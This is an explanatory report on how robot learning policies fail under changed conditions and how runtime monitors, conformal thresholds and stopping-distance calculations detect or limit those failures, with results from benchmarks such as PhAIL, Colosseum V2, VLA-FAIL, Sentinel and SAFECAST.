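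A good average can also hide a severe failure under one condition. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a VLA whose success rate fell by only 1.6 points when the light changed and 1.1 when the background changed, but from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. That model might still suit a company whose cameras are fixed in place, but the company would need the score for each condition to know.

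### Accidental cues

A policy can succeed in training by relying on a cue that only happened to accompany the right action. To look for such cues, Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into two kinds. Adding unrelated objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target reduced success sharply. The researchers concluded that the models had memorized where the object usually was. That would also explain why the added objects mattered so little, since an arm that reaches for a remembered place doesn't need to pick out the target.

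Rewording the instructions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, so the researchers tried giving it no instruction at all. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. They then changed which task the instruction named, for example replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. If each scene in the training data comes with only one task, the model can predict the action from the image alone and do well in training without using the instruction.

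A robot's score can hold steady under reworded instructions for very different reasons. The VLA in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* lost nothing when the instructions changed, because a separate planner interprets the words before they reach the part that moves the arm. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, replaced instructions with random English words and found that a small policy called ACT did almost as well as before, presumably because it ignores instructions. For π0.5 controlling two arms, a paraphrase cut the success rate by 64% and random words cut it by 91%. π0.5 looks worse than ACT on a simple robustness measure, but its movements depend on the instruction, which matters in a warehouse where each order names a different item.

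### How small errors grow

A policy trained by imitation learning can also end up in unfamiliar situations because its errors compound, even if its surroundings don't change. Physical Intelligence's examples are a gripper in slightly the wrong spot, a missed grasp and an object knocked over.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that, at worst, the resulting error grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as long as the situation is familiar. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number of wrong steps would be $\epsilon T$. In the worst case, however, the robot never gets back to a familiar situation, so a mistake at step $t$ spoils all the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

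$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

A policy that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps would average 0.01 wrong steps over a 100-step task if its mistakes did not lead to others, and up to 0.5 in the worst case. Over 1,000 steps, which take 20 seconds at 50 actions a second, the figures are 0.1 and about 50, so making the task ten times longer multiplies the worst case by a hundred.

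How close a real robot comes to the worst case depends on whether it can recover from a mistake. An arm that misses an item can often try again and lose only a few seconds, but it can't retrieve one that rolls off the table. The starting-pose column in the table above gives some idea of how well policies manage from an unfamiliar position. When Fei and colleagues changed only the arm's starting pose, the ten models lost between 45 and 88 points. A single slip probably does less harm, because a new starting pose may be further from the training data than a typical slip.

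The usual remedy is to add examples of recovery. Amin and colleagues did this for their espresso and laundry robots by collecting expert corrections that began from positions the robots had reached through their own errors.

### Whether broader training helps

Training a model on many tasks should leave fewer situations that are unfamiliar to it. The Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning group tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The group pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on single tasks, and compared it with policies trained from scratch on one task. The comparison used 1,800 trials on real robots, plus 200 simulated runs for nearly every combination of task, policy and condition.

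The researchers took unusual care to keep the comparison fair. Operators didn't know which policy was running, since knowing could lead them to place the objects more conveniently or wait longer before giving up. The policies ran in random order. Before each real trial, the operator saw an image of the required scene laid over the live camera picture and moved the objects until the two matched. Every policy was tested on the same arrangement before the operator set up the next one. Other staff later rechecked about a quarter of the real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

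Broader training helped most when conditions changed. In normal conditions, the fine-tuned model did significantly better than the single-task policy on 3 of 16 simulated tasks. When conditions differed from those in training (distribution shift), it did significantly better on 10 of 16, although success rates dropped on most tasks. The evidence from real robots is more limited. There, the fine-tuned model did significantly better on two of three tasks in normal conditions and two of five under distribution shift. The researchers aimed for tasks that policies would complete about half the time, to make differences easier to see, so the success rates don't indicate how a finished product would perform.

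On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model did much worse than the single-task policy. It succeeded in 33.5% of 200 runs, and in 89 runs the arm had not left its starting pose when time ran out. This didn't happen under distribution shift. The arm may have stalled because the person steering the robot in the demonstrations sometimes hesitated before moving. If the policy imitates that hesitation, the arm stays still and the camera image doesn't change, so the policy makes the same choice again. Nothing in this loop detects that the task isn't progressing. Obstacle sensors won't detect it either, because a motionless arm isn't about to hit anything, so the robot needs a separate monitor that checks for progress.

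### A picking test on a real robot

Lack of progress was also the main problem in a test close to warehouse work. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four models on a Franka arm that moved goods from one bin to another. The arm had a two-finger gripper, one camera on its wrist and another behind its shoulder. The goods (wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries) were familiar, since all four models had trained on the same 13 hours of demonstrations with them. A scheduler chose the next model at random. The operator didn't know which model was running and could intervene only to trigger a safety stop. People also did the job by controlling the same arm remotely, so its mechanical limits affected them too.

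Many robot tests count the successes before a deadline. Arkhangelskiy instead recorded the time $T$ that each item took and plotted the share finished by time $t$, which is $F(t) = P(T \le t)$. An item that the robot lost outside the workspace counts as taking forever, so the curve levels off below 100%. How fast the curve rises gives the robot's speed, and the level it reaches gives its reliability. The area above the curve, up to a limit of 240 seconds, is the average time per item with every failure counted as 240 seconds:

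$$\text{average time} = \int_0^{240} \bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

The choice of deadline can change which robot ranks higher. If robot A places 60% of its items in 10 seconds each and loses the rest, while robot B places 95% of its items but takes 40 seconds for each, then A ranks higher with a 30-second deadline and B ranks higher with a 60-second one. The ranking in the real data also depended on how speed was measured. GR00T N1.6 had the most successes within 30 seconds. ACT was often quick but sometimes very slow, and it was the most likely to beat the human time when Arkhangelskiy compared random items.

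| Controller | Average time per item | Speed relative to human | Items lost outside the workspace | Completion, camera and target bin on same side | Completion, on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human by remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | – | – | – |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% | 51.1% | 45.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 3.5% | 57.8% | 35.6% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 5.7% | 35.6% | 31.6% |
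| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 4.9% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

Even the best models took about seven times as long as a person. Epoch AI gives a range of 3 to 10 times for robots in general. For all four models, running out of time was the most common reason for an unfinished job. SmolVLA needed by far the most safety stops. The paper gives two different counts for these, 12% and 19% of its runs.

The last two columns show the effect of a change in the arrangement. When the shoulder camera and the target bin were on opposite sides, the other bin partly hid the target from the camera. GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 points and π0.5's by 6, which reversed their ranking. Laboratories that placed the camera on different sides would therefore have recommended different models.

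Arkhangelskiy also argues that most robot tests are too small. Thirteen well-known papers on real robots, including the espresso and laundry study by Amin and colleagues, typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in seven out of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. He estimates that telling apart two policies whose success rates differ by five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials per object.

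Comparing whole curves distinguished ACT from the two leading models with only 25 to 30 runs per object. This method needs fewer runs partly because it tests for any difference between the curves, including differences in speed that a count of successes leaves out. It still couldn't distinguish π0.5 from GR00T with about 35 runs per object. The rankings also apply only to one arm, one task and each model's default training settings, which a company would normally adjust before using the model.

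### Unfamiliar weight, softness and friction

Camera images don't show how heavy, soft or slippery something is. A full carton may look just like an empty one, so a policy that relies on images will use the grip and speed that suited similar-looking cartons in training. It can correct the movement only after contact. An unfamiliar weight can make a robot fail. In simulation, Dai and colleagues' walking robot nearly always failed under five times its heaviest training load.

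Too much friction can be as bad for a walking robot as too little. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how Fauna Robotics, which Amazon now owns, taught a robot to walk on almost every surface the company tried. Then a very high-friction, textured carpet tripped the robot, and the staff bought a lot of carpets. This response is sensible, but it only covers surfaces that someone thinks to buy.

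Fragile objects cause a related problem. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which the research company Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose AI models write code to steer a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice runs per task and then faced scenes with new layouts and lighting. All nine steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without moving any. They did much worse at handling objects, placing only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. Telling a model that an object is fragile helps only if the software that moves the hand then uses a gentler grip. In a separate experiment, the instructions described a dish as fragile, yet seven models broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest score in the main test.

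### Unfamiliar objects in fields

Stopping for unidentified objects, as Deere's tractors do, doesn't help if the network labels an object wrongly with high confidence. A typical classification network computes a score $z_i$ for each class it knows and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a simplified farm network can label objects only as soil, crop or person, and it gives scores of 6, 2 and 1 to the fallen billboard from Deere's example. The share for soil is then 98%. This means only that the billboard resembles soil much more than it resembles a crop or a person. The billboard may still be unlike anything in the training data.

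Taking more images gives less protection than it would if misses were independent, because dust or tall maize that hides someone in one image usually hides them in the next. For example, a tractor's network that needs about 100 ms per image processes 20 images in two seconds. If it missed a person in half of all images, the chance of missing them in all 20 would be about one in a million with independent misses, but higher when dust or maize keeps hiding them.

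This also affects how developers should test a farm detector. Neighboring frames of a recording are almost identical, so randomly splitting one recording between training and testing puts near-copies of the test images in the training set. A harder and more useful test holds out entire fields and seasons. It also counts missed people separately, since an average over all classes mostly reflects soil and crops. The robot benchmarks above can't replace such a test, because they use tables, bins and indoor scenes without dust, rain or growing plants.

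### How well simulation predicts real results

Many of these results come from simulation. Morgan and colleagues checked how closely their simulator matched reality by rebuilding five of its tasks with a real arm. They trained an ACT policy on these tasks and ran 20 trials per task in each of seven conditions, for a total of 700.

Across the 35 pairs of task and condition, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.7 ($R^2$ = 0.49). The simulator also overestimated success rates. On the best-fit line, a real success rate of 50% corresponds to 58% in simulation, and individual tasks could be much further off.

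The simulator was better at predicting how much a change would reduce a policy's success rate. Morgan and colleagues divided each success rate by the rate in unchanged conditions and found that simulation and reality then differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. If a policy keeps 80% of its normal success rate in simulation when the table changes color, a typical error would put the real figure at about 68% or 92%. That is accurate enough to find a policy's worst weaknesses, but far too coarse to tell 99% reliability from 99.9%.

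The seven real-world conditions also left out the hardest cases. The researchers changed the object's size and color, the lighting, the background and the table's color, and removed the instruction, but they didn't move the camera. The effect of removing the instruction was easy to predict, because ACT seems to ignore instructions. Their simulator also treats objects as rigid and doesn't model uncertain friction or the way surfaces stick and then slip, so its results are weak evidence of how robots would perform with soft packaging or on wet floors.

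Developers often only need to know which of several policies is best, and simulation may be good enough for that. Nvidia reports that the rankings in its RoboLab simulator correlate strongly with those in RoboArena, which uses real robots. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also describes PolaRiS, another simulated benchmark, as correlating well with real performance. However, a correct ranking doesn't show how often the best policy will fail.

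A ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialized robot models. Understanding Robots found that it led because it excelled at tasks that require general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that require precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and a few more of these could have put another model first.

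Simulated and real results can differ for reasons unrelated to physics. In the Toyota study, two tasks went better on the real robot than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator's time limit was probably cutting off slow attempts. When the researchers applied the same limit to the real trials, the success rate dropped to a similarly low level. The software around a model also affects results. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve test in which real arms had to stand three bottles upright. With the same AI model and new control tools, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A test result therefore applies to the whole robot, and a company that uses the same model with different control software needs to test again.

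People are harder to simulate than objects such as bottles. When Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse picking robot in simulation, it assumed that workers would always go to the nearest robot. According to Understanding Robots, they didn't always do so, which had a huge impact on how well the company's algorithms performed. A wrong assumption about where people walk could also make a simulated collision rate too low.

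## Experiments on detecting failure while the robot is running

No test before deployment can cover every situation a robot will meet, so engineers also use runtime monitors, which are programs that watch the robot while it works and raise an alarm when failure seems likely. The robot then responds with a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or calling a person. A monitor may miss a failure, raise a false alarm during a run that would have succeeded, or raise a correct alarm too late for the fallback to help.

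In most of the experiments below, "failure" means that the robot didn't complete its task, whether or not it endangered anyone. A perfect detector of such failures would raise an alarm when an arm freezes harmlessly above a bin, but not when an arm swings past a worker's face and then places its item correctly.

### Distance from the training data

A monitor can check whether the robot's current situation resembles its training data. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does this using the VLA's features, which are the numbers that enter the last layer of its neural network. These features summarize the scene in the form the model uses to choose its actions.

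The researchers first run the model over all the demonstrations used to fine-tune it and record the features. From these they compute the average, $\mu$, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. While the robot works, the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance between the current features $f$ and that average:

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f-\mu)$$

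If the features vary independently, this distance is the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in units of that feature's normal spread. It therefore grows with how unusual a deviation is for that feature, whatever the deviation's absolute size. For example, if two features are both 10 units from their averages, one that normally varies by 10 units adds 1 to the total, while one that normally varies by 1 unit adds 100.

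A VLA has separate features for each action in a chunk, so the monitor keeps an average and a covariance matrix for each position in the chunk and uses the largest distance. Many VLAs build their actions from random noise, which would change the features even if the scene stayed the same. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by using the same noise every time they compute features for the monitor.

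The method needs no examples of failure and adds only 1 to 3 ms to the time the VLA takes to compute a chunk. But it needs the fine-tuning data, which a company that buys a ready-trained robot may not have.

Its main weakness is that an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure. Agia tested this in simulation by changing the size and proportions of a box that two robots had to close. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these runs, but three monitors that compared camera features with those from earlier runs raised an alarm in every successful run. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends judging a monitor by whether it catches the model's actual errors.

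### Disagreement between successive plans

A policy that outputs actions in chunks often computes a new chunk before it has used up the old one. Both chunks then contain predictions for some of the same moments, and in normal operation these predictions roughly agree. If successive chunks alternate between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the robot may hit it.

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, measures this disagreement. Comparing two single plans could mislead it, because many policies choose at random between several good movements. At each step, Sentinel therefore draws many plans from the policy and compares the whole distributions. If half the plans go left and half go right both times, the distributions match and the score stays low. After $j$ updates, the score is

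$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(P_i,\, P'_{i+1})$$

where $P_i$ and $P'_{i+1}$ are the old and new distributions over the moments that both plans cover, and $D$ is a statistical distance between them. Because the score is a running total, slight jitter can trigger an alarm if it continues for long enough.

In the simulated box-closing task, this score caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. Agia also tested it on a real robot that pushed a chair, using 10 successful and 10 failed runs. The score caught eight of the failures and raised one false alarm. With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

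*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that drawing 10 plans instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower. VLA-FAIL avoids this delay by comparing only the plans that the robot computes anyway. It takes the average difference between the unused part of the old plan and the start of the new one, then divides it by how far the robot moves in that stretch, because a 1 cm disagreement matters more in a slow, precise movement. It also averages the result over several updates, because a single change of plan is normal. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this mismatch or the feature distance exceeds its threshold.

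Seligmann and colleagues tested all these methods on six real tasks with two VLAs, running each policy about 80 times. They set the thresholds from 20 successful runs and aimed to limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. The table shows the share of failures each method caught on five of the tasks when π0.5 controlled the robot.

| Task | Feature distance | Sentinel's score | Plan mismatch | VLA-FAIL (distance or mismatch) | VLA-FAIL's false alarms |
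|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (high precision) | 3% | 62% | 82% | 82% | 14% |
| Stack T (high precision) | 53% | 14% | 35% | 66% | 0% |
| Drawer (long, several stages) | 61% | 69% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen (long, several stages) | 1% | 74% | 89% | 89% | 12% |
| Mixer (depends on the instruction) | 24% | 7% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

None of the methods worked well on every task. Plan mismatch worked well when the failing robot made jerky movements. Feature distance was more useful when the robot kept repeating a failed attempt or made default movements unrelated to the scene. It also tended to raise alarms earlier, because it needs no averaging over time.

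Results also depended on the policy. With the other VLA, X-VLA, VLA-FAIL caught between 52% and 100% of failures on these tasks, with false alarms in up to 17% of successful runs. Sentinel's score caught none of X-VLA's failures on these five tasks, although it caught all of them on the sixth and between 36% and 67% in simulation. Seligmann and colleagues drew only 32 plans per step to compute Sentinel's score and were comparing it with their own method, so it might do better in an independent test. Still, a company can't assume that a monitor tested on one policy will work on another. Some of the false-alarm rates are also based on very few runs, and the 17% is probably one false alarm in six successful runs.

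VLA-FAIL can miss a failure in which the features look normal and the plans agree. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. For the same reason, VLA-FAIL would probably miss the failure in the Toyota study in which the arm never left its starting pose.

### A classifier trained on past failures

If a company has recordings of failed runs, it can train a monitor to recognize them. Gu and colleagues' monitor, SAFE, uses a small neural network $g$ that converts the VLA's features $e$ at each moment into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor then adds these numbers up:

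$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the network's output to the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. The network trains in under a minute and runs in less than a millisecond.

Gu and colleagues hoped that one such classifier would also work on new tasks. In their simulations with one VLA, features from failed runs had ended up in the same region whatever the task. They then tested the idea on a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. They recorded 30 successes and 30 failures per task, 780 runs in all, and repeatedly left three tasks out of training.

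The percentages here show how often a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%. SAFE reached 87% on the tasks it was trained on but only 64% on new tasks. A simpler method, which checked whether the features were closer to past failures or past successes, reached 80% and 60%. SAFE's lead on new tasks was smaller than the typical variation between repeats of the experiment. It did better on new tasks in simulation, averaging 78%.

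A warehouse that adds a packing job would therefore benefit from recording failures of that job. A stowing arm that handles 300 items an hour at 99% reliability would produce 30 failures in about ten hours. Accidents that injure people are far rarer, and nobody would stage them to collect data, so the classifier would have few or no examples of the failures that matter most.

Such tests can also accidentally make a monitor look better than it is. In one of the simulators, successful runs ended when the task was done, while failed runs always lasted until the time limit. A classifier that only counted seconds would have scored perfectly. Gu and colleagues prevented this by scoring all runs of a task over the same length of time.

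SAFE measured warning time against the moment in each failed run when people said they would have stepped in. In simulation, its classifier often raised the alarm before that moment, and with one VLA it flagged 40% of failures right after the first time step. The robot had done almost nothing by then, so the classifier was probably responding to the task or the starting scene. Such early alarms could help a robot avoid jobs it is likely to fail, but they don't show that the classifier would detect an item slipping from the gripper.

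SAFE had trouble with runs in which the robot ran out of time without doing anything obviously wrong. Such runs were the main problem in Arkhangelskiy's bin-picking test.

### Judging progress from video

Recognizing a lack of progress requires some understanding of the task, so the second part of Sentinel uses a vision-language model (a general-purpose AI model that accepts images and text) to monitor the robot. The model receives camera images from the start of the run up to the present, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The two times help it judge whether a slow robot will still finish. The model reasons about this information and outputs either "ok" or "failure".

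In the chair test, OpenAI's GPT-4o caught nine of the ten failures and raised no false alarms. Its alarms came 12.9 seconds into the run on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for the disagreement score. When Agia stopped the robot on either alarm, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

The video check helped most when the robots failed while moving smoothly, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In simulated tests with mainly this sort of failure, the disagreement score alone caught 44% of failures, while the score and the video check together caught 93%. The false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points because each additional monitor adds false alarms of its own.

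The model needed video to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. When Agia gave it a single image of the box-closing task, it classified every successful run as a failure, compared with 9% of successful runs when it had video. Even with video, it missed 23% of the failures in that task, partly because jerky movements are hard to see.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. A delivery robot moving at 7 km/h would travel 27 meters in that time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are probably faster and better at judging video, but a query to a remote server still depends on the network connection. Agia uses the disagreement score to detect urgent failures and the video check to detect failures that can wait.

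### Setting the alarm threshold

The other monitors output a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing this threshold from past runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Engineers run the robot until they have $n$ successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

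$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a 5% target, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest score.

The next successful run brings the list to 100 scores. If that run resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how the monitor computes them.

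The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. With any particular set, the true rate will usually lie between about 2% and 10%. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure.

Small calibration sets also cause problems. A 5% target requires at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores. Agia's chair test used 10, which can guarantee a rate no lower than one in eleven, or 9%. Seligmann and colleagues used 20, which makes the threshold the highest score, so one odd run can raise it far enough to hide many failures. They give this as a reason some methods caught so few failures on some tasks.

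The most serious limit is that the monitor's guarantee assumes future runs resemble the calibration runs, even though distribution shift is the main reason for having a monitor. Suppose the highest scores in successful runs follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is then about 13.3. If new lighting raises every score by 2 points without affecting the robot's success, 26% of successful runs will trigger the alarm. A shift that lowered the scores would cause the monitor to miss more failures.

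Gu and colleagues confirmed this when they calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. False alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five sets of tests, including the one on the real arm.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the damage by deliberately changing the conditions. They add irrelevant objects to the scene, clutter the background or reword the instruction, and run the robot again. They use the recordings to both train and calibrate a SAFE-style classifier, so its threshold accounts for some shifted conditions.

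They tested this on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting poses. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of failures caught (recall) with the share of alarms that were correct (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Monitor | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
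| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The altered runs helped with both policies, but with π0, raising an alarm in every run still gave a higher F1 score than SAFECAST. This is partly because constant alarms score well on F1 when failures are common, and about 58% of the π0 test runs failed. On a robot that fails 1% of the time, the same strategy would have an F1 of 0.02. Even so, SAFECAST's F1 of 0.54 means it missed many failures, raised many false alarms, or both.

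Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the guarantee, and that it may fail if the robot meets changes unlike the ones they made. Using a larger mix of changes, which also included new lighting and table textures, didn't solve this. In simulation, it generally did worse than using only extra objects and reworded instructions.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms on a busy robot, because each successful action can trigger one. A stowing arm that handles 300 items an hour at 99% reliability has 297 successes and 3 failures. If its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes, the attendant gets about 3 correct alarms and 15 false ones every hour. An attendant with twenty such arms would get about five false alarms a minute.

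When most alarms are false, people tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully or switch the alarm off, a problem long recognized in hospitals and industrial control rooms. The share of failures caught then depends on the attendant as well as the software. The experiments above don't measure this effect, because they compared the alarms with how each run ended and didn't require anyone to respond.

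Engineers can lower the target false-alarm rate, but the detector will then miss more failures. A 1% target would cut the stowing arm's false alarms to about three an hour. Calibration requires at least 99 successful runs for a 1% target and 999 for a 0.1% target. The arm could collect 999 runs in under four hours, but a tractor that finishes one or two fields a day would need more than a year.

The best threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. If $p$ is the probability of failure, an alarm is worthwhile when

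$$p \times \text{cost of a missed failure} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If a missed failure takes ten minutes to clear up and a false alarm takes 30 seconds to check, the system should alert the attendant to anything with more than about a 5% chance of failing. If the failure could injure someone, a much smaller chance is enough to justify an alert. Conformal calibration reflects these consequences only if engineers consider them when they choose the target.

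False alarms are also easier to tolerate when the fallback is less disruptive. Deere's remote staff, for example, restart a stopped tractor within seconds. A robot could also slow down or take another picture when the score is low, and call a person only when it is high.

### When stopping is dangerous

Ferreira and colleagues found that few studies of monitors investigate what the machine should do after an alarm. It could switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the faulty learned part, but a robot that relies on cameras often has no other way of knowing what is around it. The usual fallbacks are therefore to hand control to a person or to brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be hazardous when the machine needs a fast reaction, and that braking may be unsafe for a car on a highway.

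Stopping can also be dangerous for warehouse and delivery robots. An arm that stops with a heavy box in the air has to keep holding it, and if the emergency stop also cuts the suction, the box falls. A vehicle with a raised load can tip over if it brakes hard. Lowering the load first is usually better, if nobody is standing underneath.

A walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. Its fallback has to bring both feet to the ground and keep the balance controller running, even if the arms have stopped.

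A drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and then it has to land somewhere free of people. Ferreira and colleagues note that finding pedestrians in camera images during an emergency landing requires a neural network. The emergency landing may therefore depend on the same kind of component whose failure triggered it. One project they describe combined three checks on the landing system's perception, including one that examined parts of the image at higher resolution.

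All of these fallbacks take time. If an arm needs three seconds to lower a box, the alarm has to come at least three seconds before the arm would drop it. Most of the experiments don't measure how long before a failure the alarm comes. For example, Agia's figure of 9.6 seconds for the complete Sentinel system is the average time from the start of the run to the alarm. He describes the system as detecting failures while they happen, not predicting them.

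Sometimes the robot can repair the error and carry on. Ferreira and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as switching to a backup sensor or using software to remove fog or raindrops from the image. They also suggest using a less specific label, so that a system that can't tell a car from a truck would report a "vehicle", which is enough if the robot only has to avoid it.

A monitor can also check for danger directly. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, engineers turn the requirement that a mobile robot must not hit anyone into a rule that software can check. The rule compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A robot that moves at 2 meters per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows by 2 meters per second every second needs 1.2 meters to stop, so it must start braking before an obstacle is closer than that. This check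 needs no training data and works whether or not the task is going well. However, the laser can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot will also stop for harmless objects.

Seligmann and colleagues say that robots near people can't rely on failure predictions alone for safety. Such robots also need either a safety function that works when the monitor misses something, or a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes any that would lead to an unsafe state.

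## What mathematics and statistics can guarantee

Engineers can prove, under certain assumptions, that a safety function or safety filter will keep a robot from hitting someone. They can also calculate the probability of an accident from a model of the robot and the people near it, or use a long run without accidents to work out how high the accident rate could still be. The mathematics is reliable in each case, but whether the result applies to a real robot depends on the assumptions, and the weakest of these usually concern the robot's perception.

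### The distance a robot needs to stop

The braking-distance check described earlier works for a pallet, which stands still, but a robot needs more room to stop for a person, who may keep walking towards it while it brakes. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) gives guidance on a method that accounts for this movement. External sensors monitor the work area, and the robot must keep a minimum distance from people.

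Suppose the robot moves at speed $v_r$, takes a time $t_r$ to react and brakes at a rate $a$, while a person approaches at speed $v_h$. The robot stops after $t_r + v_r/a$, and the person keeps walking for all of that time. The robot itself covers $v_r t_r$ before the brakes act and $v_r^2/2a$ while they do. The minimum distance is the sum:

$$S = v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

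Safety standards assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² stops in one second, over a distance of one meter. If braking starts after a delay of 22 ms, the robot travels another 4 cm during the delay, and the person covers 1.64 m before the robot stops. The robot therefore needs a separation of about 2.7 m to stop before reaching a person who is walking toward it. With a delay of 180 ms, it needs about 3.2 m. Both delays come up again in the hazard analysis below.

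The faster reaction therefore saves a little over half a meter. Halving the robot's speed saves three times as much, because a slower robot brakes for less time and over a shorter distance. At 1 m/s, 1.5 m is enough even with the longer delay.

If the distance is right, the robot will have stopped by the time the person reaches it. But the result is sensitive to the inputs. If oil on the floor halves the braking rate, the required distance rises from 2.7 m to 5.3 m. If instead the person runs at 4 m/s, it rises to 5.1 m. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855* (2024), the British edition of the international standard for positioning safety sensors, does not cover running, jumping or falling, but it includes a new calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction.

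Braking is also harder to predict on some robots than on others. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the standard's formula to a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone crosses it. The humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The engineers could only use the longest stopping time they had measured, so they don't call the resulting distance certified.

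The full formula adds allowances for how far a hand can reach into a sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. For a light curtain that detects objects of at least $d$ millimeters, the reach allowance is $8(d-14)$ mm, or about 13 cm if $d$ is 30.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured the errors of four types of neural network that locate people in camera images. They compared the networks' output with motion-capture data from markers on one person. Within 4 m of the camera, the networks that located the whole body usually estimated its depth to within 10 cm. At 6 m, the error for some individual body parts exceeded half a meter. The delay between taking an image and slowing the robot added as much as 1.4 m to the required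 distance between person and robot, about as far as a person walks in almost 0.9 seconds.

With the best network, a robot arm finished a screwing job at least 15% sooner than with a laser scanner, which has to allow for a larger intrusion distance. But in some poses, one of the methods didn't detect the person. An allowance of 30 cm is enough when the person is up to 30 cm closer than the network estimates, but no allowance is enough when the person isn't detected, because there is then no distance to compare with $S$. Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study that would still need certification.

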